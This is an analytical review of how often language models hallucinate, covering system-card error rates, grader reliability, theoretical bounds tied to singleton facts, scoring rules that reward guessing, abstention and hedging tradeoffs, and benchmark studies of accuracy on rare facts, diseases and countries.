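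The GPT-5.2 card reports absolute hallucination rates for five kinds of prompt, including financial and tax questions and legal and regulatory ones. With browsing, each rate was below 1%, presumably as a share of claims. This is reassuring about each subject as a whole, but high-stakes subjects can include both common and rare facts. Thousands of pages give the usual dose of a common painkiller, while very few may give the filing rules of a county court. The rate on legal prompts could be below 1% even if 30% of claims about obscure rules were wrong, provided such claims made up no more than about 3% of the total.

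### How reliable the grader is

All these figures depend on a language model's judgement. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls a factuality measure based on ChatGPT queries a great idea, but expresses surprise that OpenAI did not seem to use several levels of error checking.

The 75% agreement between people and the grader may be better than it sounds. If they had disagreed about a quarter of ordinary claims, with the grader finding more errors than the people did, the grader would have marked at least 12.5% of the claims false, even if the two never agreed on an error. That rate seems high for ordinary claims, so the sample probably contained an unusual number of doubtful ones, and agreement on everyday claims is likely to be higher. OpenAI's review of the disagreements is also encouraging, though it could not reveal errors that both missed.

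A grader can make two kinds of mistake. If e is the true error rate, s the share of false claims the grader catches, and f the share of true claims it wrongly marks as false, then

measured rate = s × e + f × (1 − e).

A measured rate of 0.8% means that the grader's false-alarm rate, f, can be no higher than about 0.8%, but the grader could still be missing many errors. If it caught only half of the false claims, the true error rate could be as high as 1.6%.

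The grader is most likely to miss errors where the web has little to check a claim against. The GPT-5 card describes an "unsure" mark for the public tests but none for ChatGPT prompts. A grader that passes claims it cannot verify will miss false statements about obscure subjects, while one that fails them will count true statements about those subjects as errors. Braslavski and colleagues had a similar difficulty with rivers, because the gap they measured between famous and obscure ones changed with the pages they chose to check against.

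Missed errors about rare facts affect the level of the measured error rate more than its trend. Suppose an old model makes eight errors about common facts and two about rare facts per 1,000 claims, and a new model makes two of each. The true reduction is 60%. A grader that catches 90% of the common errors and half of the rare ones would report a reduction of 66%. This only slightly overstates the real improvement, but the grader still misses half of the errors about rare facts in both models.

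### What the sample leaves out

A sample of current use contains only the questions people still ask. Someone who got a false answer about a local ancestor or a rare disease may have stopped asking such questions, which lowers the average error rate without any change in the model. With the error rates from the earlier example, 1% on common facts and 40% on rare ones, the average would fall from 2.95% to 1.78% if rare questions fell from 5% to 2% of the total. OpenAI avoids this problem when it compares models within a card, because it gives them the same prompts. But the rate can still mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of how well the model serves everybody who might use it.

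Privacy rules also narrow the sample. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI simulated the new model's release by having it rewrite the last response in past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI used only conversations without images, from users who let it use their data to improve its models. Professionals with confidential material may be more likely to opt out, and they may ask more specialised questions than most people. Removing personal details can also cause measurement errors. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspected that this step had led its monitor to report facts as fabricated when they were not. Questions about obscure people may be affected most, because they depend on the details that this step removes.

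The test settings also have to match ordinary use. OpenAI ran the tests in its GPT-5.2 announcement at maximum reasoning effort. But for safety evaluations in the August 2026 card, it used the lowest settings because they cover the vast majority of use. Software that calls the models through OpenAI's API often doesn't use browsing, so error rates measured with browsing don't apply to it.

*GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* criticizes OpenAI's announcements for comparing the company's models only with one another. The rates therefore cannot be used to tell whether ChatGPT errs more or less often than its competitors on the same questions.

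### A breakdown that would test the view

An average over real use limits how high the error rate on rare facts can be. If 5% of claims concern rare facts and 0.8% of all claims are wrong, then at most 16% of the claims about rare facts can be wrong, even if every error is among them. That is well below the 40% in the worked example. If the grader misses half of the errors about rare facts, the maximum rises to 32%.

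Finding the actual figure would require results broken down by how rare the facts are. The cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 divide hallucination results by topic, by stakes or by whether a user complained, but not by rarity. The public tests in the GPT-5 card come closest. OpenAI found that with browsing off, the share of gpt-5-thinking's claims that were wrong rose from 1.1% for broad concepts to 1.4% for specific objects and 3.7% for biographies. With browsing on, it rose only from 0.7% to 1.0%. But the biographies are of notable people, so these tests barely cover rare facts.

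OpenAI already uses a language model to sort prompts by topic, and it could similarly sort claims by rarity, by counting mentions in an open collection of text. It would need to classify claims instead of prompts, since a question about a famous person can lead to an obscure detail. For each level of rarity, it could then publish its share of all claims, the error rate with and without browsing, and the share of claims the grader could not verify. Specialists would have to check a sample of the rarest claims by hand. A sample of 10,000 responses should be large enough, since at eight claims per response it would contain about 4,000 claims about rare facts if these made up 5% of the total.

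The average would be a fair guide for most users if the error rate on the rarest facts were close to it and fell with it from one model to the next. If the error rate on those facts were many times higher and stayed there while the average fell, the published improvement would mostly be on facts that users could easily have found elsewhere.

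## The view that the fault lies in guessing, not in rarity

On the third view, rarity explains why a model lacks a fact, but the model hallucinates only if it guesses, and developers can discourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, produces a base model that is bound to make some errors. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to make it more helpful and accurate. According to Kalai and colleagues, errors survive this stage because developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing.

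### Why error-free text would still produce errors

Training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. To show that this does not explain every error, Kalai and colleagues assume that the text contains none. A model could then avoid errors entirely by replying "I don't know" to everything or by reciting its training text word for word. But either model would be poor at predicting new text, which is the goal of pretraining, so the theory concerns models that predict it well.

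The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the same source as the training text, and half are random picks from all the plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to any statement. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the model counts as accepting a statement when it gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise as rejecting it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

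error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, simply scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions.

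Both kinds of misjudgement lead to errors in writing. If the model accepts a falsehood, it writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/E, more than twice the falsehood's share of the test. If the model rejects a true statement, it gives too little probability to something that occurs in real text. When δ is small, the missing probability has to go to other statements the model rejects, nearly all of which are false.

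Suppose a model has to state a birthday that never appeared in its training text. With no information about the date, it gives each of the 365 possibilities a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets half the test wrong, and δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess would be wrong.

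Birthdays are arbitrary facts, so knowing everyone else's gives no clue to the missing one. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can judge the spelling of a sentence it has never seen, and the minimum error rate is close to zero. A model can also misjudge because it is badly suited to a task. When OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, probably because it processes text in chunks instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out as it reasoned, counted correctly.

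### The singleton bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already linked the errors of base models to singleton facts, those that appear exactly once in the training data. They used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%.

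The same reasoning applies to birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated base model states birthdays for such people roughly as often as real text does and gets nearly all of them wrong, so it gets at least about 20% of birthdays wrong overall.

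The singleton share is a percentage of statements, not people. If 200 obscure people appear in one statement each and 50 celebrities share the other 800 statements, the singleton share is 20%, although 80% of the people are singletons.

This argument is about errors on facts the model never saw, and the singletons only indicate how many of those there are. A model could memorise every singleton perfectly and the bound would still hold. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton share. The bound therefore explains why models err on missing facts, but not why they would do worse on a fact they saw once than on one they saw a thousand times. The gradual decline in accuracy as facts get rarer needs another explanation, such as imperfect learning.

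In full, the bound for a singleton share s and N training examples is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

with at least 99% probability. Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance, and it matters unless N is very large. With a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton share of 20%, a million birthday statements guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while 100 million guarantee about 18%.

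Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on trained models. They found that the links between singletons, miscalibration and hallucination held qualitatively, but that the coefficients varied a lot with the type and size of model and with the data. A developer therefore could not calculate a hallucination rate from the singleton share of a training set alone.

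### What the bound leaves open

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that training questions come from the same mix as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues accept that real conditions differ, but expect the differences to cause more errors.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary could make the bound too high, because some unseen facts, such as an obscure person's country, are easier to guess. *Innovation* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala also considered a weaker assumption, under which some unseen statements can be more likely than average to be true, but only by up to a fixed factor. It also separates their claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate from their estimate of how often it does. The estimate has an error term that grows with the size of the training set relative to the number of unseen statements.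 If the training set is large enough, the bound becomes uninformative without a further assumption about probabilities.

More basically, the bound sets no minimum error rate for a model that abstains. Suppose that real text gives a date in 90% of the places where a birthday could appear and abstains in the other 10%. A model that always abstains on unseen birthdays differs from real text by 90 percentage points, so δ is 0.9 and cancels the rest of the formula. Including abstentions in the training text does not solve the problem by itself, because a base model learns to abstain about as often as the text does, but not necessarily when it lacks the fact.

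OpenAI therefore describes hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid them by answering the questions it covers and replying "I don't know" to the rest. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model that does not hallucinate would have to be poorly calibrated as measured by δ. Such a model could still be calibrated in the usual sense, with its stated confidence matching its accuracy.

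Kalai and colleagues also point out that the bound does not account for invented references, a well-known kind of hallucination. Few papers should be singletons, because authors list their papers on web pages and CVs, and other papers cite them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a model can fail on facts it has seen several times, and the theory no longer gives a simple reason for the errors. Whether such facts are missing from the model or just hard to retrieve is a separate question.

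### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The second half of the argument concerns how tests are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" has none.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, scores replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" would earn 3 or 4, because it does not help the user, while a fair reply with factual errors would earn 5 or 6.

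A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

p − L(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, a tester sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

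A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 points, and 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric" that states the penalty in each question, so that the model can decide whether a guess is worthwhile.

Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA shows how much scoring matters. They reran the test first without mentioning scoring, then again after telling the models that only right answers would earn credit.

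| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.09 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini also guesses and becomes slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

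The two rows for GPT-5-mini are among the most direct evidence for the third view. The questions are equally obscure in both, and the model has the same parameters, but its wrong answers rise from 21% to 77% of questions when it is told to guess. About 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction were right, compared with only about 9% of the additional ones, so the model evidently had some ability to tell which questions it could answer.

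The evidence that grading causes the guessing is weaker. Developers choose between models by their scores, so the incentive is real, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a cautious model while most tests still reward guessing.

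When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, models adjusted to it and scored better, but they remained overconfident. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1 point, telling GPT-5 the scoring raised its average from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, and Grok 4's average rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

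### Measuring knowledge and guessing separately

AA-Omniscience, the specialist knowledge test by Jackson and colleagues, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The results also include a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so the model must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and abstained or given a partial answer on the remaining 10%. Its hallucination rate is 22 ÷ 32, or about 70%.

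Gemini 4 Carbon has a published net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its accuracy and w its share of wrong answers, both in percent, then a − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − a). The model therefore answered about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Net score | Wrong, per question not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
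| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | about 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

Fable gave more right answers than Carbon, but also nearly five times as many wrong ones. Knowledge can't easily explain a difference that large, because Carbon made fewer errors despite seeming to know less. Fable is the better model if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good; otherwise Carbon is. Fable got about a quarter of the questions it attempted wrong, compared with about 7% for Carbon, so its 70% doesn't mean that most of its answers were false.

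A model can get a very low hallucination rate by abstaining often. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. That puts its net score at 46 or lower, which means it answered no more than about 48% of questions correctly.

The revision removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and Artificial Analysis notes that this lowered most scores. The models had not become worse. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and the tester removes 10 that it got right. Its net score falls from 50 to 44, but its hallucination rate stays at 67% because correct answers don't enter that calculation. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models had memorised published answers.

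These results show that models with broadly similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they state falsehoods. It is unclear whether the remaining errors concern rare facts, because the published breakdown is by field instead of rarity.

### Guessing about things that do not exist

A test of guessing should use questions that are equally unfamiliar to every model. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, approached this by inventing 62,411 terms and names. They recombined parts of real ones, producing names such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in an open collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. They asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. They counted any reply other than an abstention as a hallucination.

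The full test covered six small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated an answer 7.3% of the time, and Gemma 3 12B did so 73.3% of the time. None of the models could have been trained on the invented concepts, so this tenfold difference must come from how readily they answer. The wording of the question also mattered. On average, the models accepted that an invented concept existed 16.2% of the time when asked directly, but made up a meaning for one 33.4% of the time.

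The contrast was sharper for GPT-OSS 20B, a model that reasons before it answers. On a smaller set of invented terms and with little reasoning, it answered that they existed only 4% of the time but gave a place of origin 73% of the time. It could apparently detect that the terms were unfamiliar, yet it still answered a question that assumed they were real.

Larger models were not consistently more careful. When asked for the location of invented events and other named things, Llama 3 8B fabricated an answer 4% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter version did so 36% of the time. This fits OpenAI's suggestion that a small model may recognise its limits more easily. For example, a model with no Māori can simply decline to answer a question in the language, but a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

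However, the low rates partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. Jung and Gonen found that the models that fabricated least, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on common concepts that do exist. Of the 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen read closely, 11 contained a false statement about a related concept.

Jung and Gonen also tested whether invented concepts can stand in for rare ones. They counted a concept as rare if it had no more than 15 matches in the open collection, and as common if it had at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.322 with those for common ones. A model that makes things up about invented concepts therefore probably answers questions about rare ones readily too.

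But a model that readily answers a question about a rare concept may be right, because the question has a true answer that the model may know. The comparison did not measure whether the answers about rare concepts were right, and a correlation of 0.755 leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained. Invented concepts are a useful test of whether a model guesses, but they cannot show how often its guesses about real, rare facts are false.

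### What abstaining costs

If guessing is the problem, models could abstain when unsure. Yona and colleagues object that this also removes many right answers, because a model's confidence poorly predicts which of its answers are wrong.

They distinguish calibration from discrimination. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence matches its accuracy on average. But its confidence doesn't help find the errors. That requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

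In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC for factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that answered 25% of questions wrongly. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still lost about 28% of them, and the loss fell below 5% only when AUROC reached 0.95.

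The 5% appears to be a share of all questions. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two overlapping bell curves, counting errors per question gives a loss of right answers close to the 52%, while counting them per answer given would make the loss more than 90%. On that reading, the simulated model goes from 75 right and 25 wrong out of 100 questions to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 abstentions, so 12% of the answers it still gives are wrong.

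Results from real models are broadly consistent with this. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are each model's accuracy minus its published score with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Right, before | Wrong, before | Right, after | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
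| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5 lost 7 points of right answers and 30 points of wrong ones, which many users would consider a good trade. An accuracy leaderboard would show only the 7-point drop. Under the bell-curve assumption, the four results correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.86, close to the range that Yona and colleagues found. The check lost few right answers relative to the errors it removed, but it still left 9% to 20% of questions with a wrong answer, and removing each further error would have meant losing more right answers.

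Gemini 4 Carbon may have done better. If it could have matched Fable's 68% correct on AA-Omniscience by guessing, abstaining lost it only about 14% of its right answers. If it could have reached 80%, abstaining lost it about 27%. Rerunning the test without allowing abstention would settle this, and would show whether newer models are better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones or just give up more right answers.

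Abstaining to avoid errors sacrifices right answers mainly about rare facts. In the worked example from the first view, a model got 1% of questions about common facts wrong and 40% of those about rare ones. A developer might leave the answers about common facts unchanged and try to remove four fifths of the errors about rare ones. With an AUROC of 0.71, this would reduce the right answers from 60 to 29 per 100 rare questions and the wrong ones from 40 to 8, with 63 abstentions. People asking about rare facts would get far fewer wrong answers, but most of the time they would get no answer.

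Discrimination may also be weaker on rare facts, which would worsen the tradeoff further. Yona and colleagues cite a study that found an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on writing biographies, a task they consider similar to answering questions about the long tail.

### Hedging instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that an unsure model should give its answer and say that it is unsure. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. Abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 right answers. If the model hedges instead, the user gets all 100, with a warning that each may be wrong.

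A warning is useful only if it matches the model's uncertainty about that particular answer. If a model hedged every answer in the same way, users couldn't tell which answers were more reliable. Yona and colleagues call this match faithful uncertainty. A model should sound unsure if it would give conflicting answers when asked the same question again, and confident if it would repeat the same answer. They argue that this is easier than eliminating errors, because the model only has to report its own uncertainty, not determine whether the answer is true.

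In the formula for expected harm, hedging can lower u, the chance that an error goes undetected, but not e, the error rate. It lowers u only if people respond to a hedge by checking the answer. It also doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently and with confidence. Yona and colleagues call these honest mistakes and expect that only greater knowledge will fix them.

Yona and colleagues reject the objection that users prefer decisive answers, arguing that a model can flag a single date or line of code as uncertain without hedging the whole reply. Others argue that models already contain a usable signal of truth and that researchers need better ways to extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that one signal covers the whole long tail, partly because detectors trained to read truthfulness from a model's internal activity often fail on new kinds of question. But they accept that such a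 signal would reduce what users lose when a model abstains.

Training a model to hedge faithfully is difficult. Developers can give it examples of suitable hedges, but the facts it can recall change during training, so an example that teaches it to hedge about a fact may be out of date by the time it has learned that fact. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. It would then appear appropriately cautious about rare facts, but its hedges would not help users tell which answers were wrong.

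## Whether rarity still predicts error in current models

Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that language models made more mistakes about obscure subjects. Recent results are more mixed, partly because some tests measure how much a model knows and others measure how often its statements are false. If the pattern still holds, hedging on every rare name would be a crude rule, but it would add caution where errors are more common.

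### The founding results

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, then compared those counts with the accuracy of models trained on that text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The prompt offered no way to decline, so the model answered the remaining questions wrongly, about 75% in the first case and under 45% in the second.

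People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with few relevant documents, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, first on a large web collection and then on the same collection without the documents relevant to 100 questions from each frequency band. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on those that had had few. The second model had also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, so the missing documents do not explain quite all of the loss. The experiment shows that a model needs the documents, but not how much each extra one helps, because the researchers removed all of a question's documents at once.

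PopQA, the test set from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, has 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. The best GPT-3 model in the study answered 35% of them correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least viewed subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so greater size helped mainly with popular subjects.

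Sun and colleagues asked language models 18,171 questions, split equally among popular, middling and obscure subjects, and told them to answer "unsure" when they lacked confidence. GPT-4's accuracy was 40% on popular subjects, 33% on middling ones and 19% on obscure ones, and it abstained more as subjects became more obscure. The open model Llama 2 abstained on 54% to 55% of questions at every level of popularity, and its wrong answers rose from 30% of questions on popular subjects to 39% on obscure ones.

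GPT-4's results also differed by topic. Among the film questions it answered, the share it got wrong rose from 20% for the most popular subjects to 57% for the least popular. For books, it fell from 52% to 42%. GPT-4 declined more than 70% of the questions about the least popular subjects on both topics, so declining often did not by itself make its remaining answers reliable. Even in 2023, GPT-4 had less knowledge of obscure subjects, but its error rate per answer also depended on how well it avoided questions it would have gotten wrong.

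Much of the argument still relies on these studies. Jung and Gonen wrote in 2026 that it is well established that hallucinations concentrate in the long tail, but two of the three works they cite for this are the 2022 studies. The forecasts in those studies have held up less well than the findings. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from BLOOM that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as BLOOM has, to do well on rare questions. They assumed that only size would change. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search, and although SimpleQA does not sort its questions by rarity, few of them are common knowledge.

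### Diagnoses of rare diseases

*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' accuracy in medical diagnosis falls steeply as diseases get rarer. The researchers gave models the clinical findings, such as seizures or short stature, from 2,000 published patient records and had them rank five possible diseases for each patient. They grouped the cases by how common the confirmed disease is in the population. The table gives the share of cases in which the top-ranked diagnosis was right.

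| System | Diseases affecting at least 1 in 100,000 people | Rarer diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41% | 4% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 47% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 50% | 22% |
| Simple retriever | 31% | 26% |

Narrower prevalence groups show an even sharper drop. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right in 46% of cases when the disease affected one to nine people in 100,000, in 18% when it affected one to nine in a million, and in 0.4% when it was rarer still. The model did somewhat worse on the few more common diseases, but there were too few cases to conclude much.

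The retriever is a program that compares the patient's findings with written profiles of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to unusual findings. It needs only one profile of each disease, however few people have written about that disease. Its accuracy over the same three groups fell only from 34% to 27% and then 25%. The findings in the rarest cases fairly often contained enough information for a correct diagnosis, but the language models failed to use it.

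The retriever's true accuracy remains uncertain. One person's account created 98.7% of the patient records, and the same person wrote many entries in the disease profiles. Jiang and colleagues had already removed findings from a profile when the patient's own publication was their only source. Removing every finding that publication supported cut accuracy to 5% on the rarest diseases and 6% on the less rare ones. Accuracy still barely varied with rarity, but the retriever lost its lead over the best language models. On 243 cases from three independent collections, it scored 23% overall and between 0% and 54% on the individual collections.

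The size of the language models' decline also depends on how the results are averaged. One well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounted for 35% of the less rare cases. When every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy on less rare diseases drops from about 40% to about 10%. That is two to six times their accuracy on the rarest diseases, instead of nine to 25 times.

A disease's prevalence also differs from its frequency in training text, since doctors may write a lot about a condition that hardly anyone has. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing diseases with similar numbers of records in their collection. The gap between rare and less rare diseases barely shrank, but one of their two comparisons had only 13 pairs of diseases. They also cite RareArena, a 2026 test that found models did no worse as prevalence fell and attributed the differences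 it did find to how often medical papers mention a disease. That result counts against using prevalence as a proxy for rarity, but it supports the idea that models do worse on what they have seldom read about.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much larger than the other language models in the table, and its decline is much smaller. With reasoning on, its first diagnosis was wrong in about half of the less rare cases and 78% of the rarest. The 78% slightly understates its error rate, because it excludes 90 of the 939 rarest cases in which the model returned no answer, and those were harder than average. Not every wrong diagnosis is a hallucination, since the models ranked several diseases and gave a confidence for each, but their confidence was far too high on the rarest diseases.

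### Countries and languages

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate, for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, eight models averaged 50% correct for the US, 49% for the UK and 20% for Nigeria. The three strongest, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% for the US and UK but 28% or 29% for Nigeria.

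The questions were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain this gap. The Nigerian answers came from official publications, so poor sourcing does not explain it either. But 81 of the 100 came from a single survey report, so a model that had not learned this report's contents would fail most of the test. Refusals counted as wrong, so the scores measure knowledge but not how often the models stated a false figure.

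There is far more text online about the US than about the UK, yet the models scored almost the same on both. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that online prominence cannot explain the models' lower scores on Nigeria. A narrower conclusion seems safer, because the amount of text about a country is a poor guide to how often that text repeats its fertility rate, and the American and British figures may both appear often enough for the models to learn them.

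A model can answer some kinds of questions about less documented countries accurately and still do badly on others. Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries and found that it correctly answered 96% of questions on culture and 98% on politics, but only 26% on statistics. Its overall accuracy ranged from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco. A country's capital and leaders appear in many documents, even if its mortality figures appear in only one table of one report. Figures are also hard for models in general, so the low score on statistics probably reflects both the rarity of these facts and the difficulty of figures.

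Other tests show similar differences between regions. *TiEBe* (2025) asked models about notable events in 22 countries. Scores for 12 countries were at least 20 percentage points below those for the US, and a country's average score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its GDP. *ListQA* (2026), which tests answers in list form, found the lowest scores for Africa and Asia. These low scores had little effect on the overall result because 78% of the test concerned North America. However, most models did better on South America than on any other region outside the US, which a simple ranking by amount of text would not predict.

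In the Nigerian test, the language of a question affected accuracy less than its subject did. Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered average accuracy by 9 points on questions about Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points on questions about the US and UK, where it had started higher. When Afolabi and colleagues kept the questions about Nigeria in the Nigerian languages but requested answers in English, accuracy hardly changed.

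A fact that is rare in one language may still be common in another. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) counted facts in a mostly English training collection and tested a model's recall of them in 12 languages. In every language, the model was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, and this pattern emerged very early in training. But it also correctly recalled many facts that seldom appeared in a given language, mainly by carrying them over from another language.

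### Saying less about obscure subjects

Some models seem to be at least as reliable on obscure subjects as on famous ones when they can choose what to mention. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about a subject, then checked a sample of the statements against the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. In one experiment, they grouped subjects by how many statements each has on Wikidata, an open database of facts.

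| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Statements with support | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coverage of known facts | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Statements with support | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Coverage of known facts | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Statements with support | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Coverage of known facts | 9% | 9% | 9% |

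GPT-5.4 covered more of the known facts about popular subjects than about less popular ones, but a smaller share of its statements about popular subjects had support. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on popular subjects by both measures, which is the older pattern. Each support percentage is based on about 500 statements. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's 7-point decline would run from about 1 to 13 points, so the decline may be very small. DeepSeek's 11-point rise is more certain.

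A model can know less about one subject than another and still make a larger share of true statements about it. Suppose a hypothetical model knows five facts about a village well and half-remembers another 15, while it knows 30 facts about a capital city well and half-remembers another 30. It is right about 95% of what it knows well and 40% of what it half-remembers. If it lists only the five facts it knows well about the village but all 60 about the capital, 95% of its statements about the village will be true, compared with 68% of those about the capital. If it also listed the 15 half-remembered facts about the village, its accuracy there would fall to 54%.

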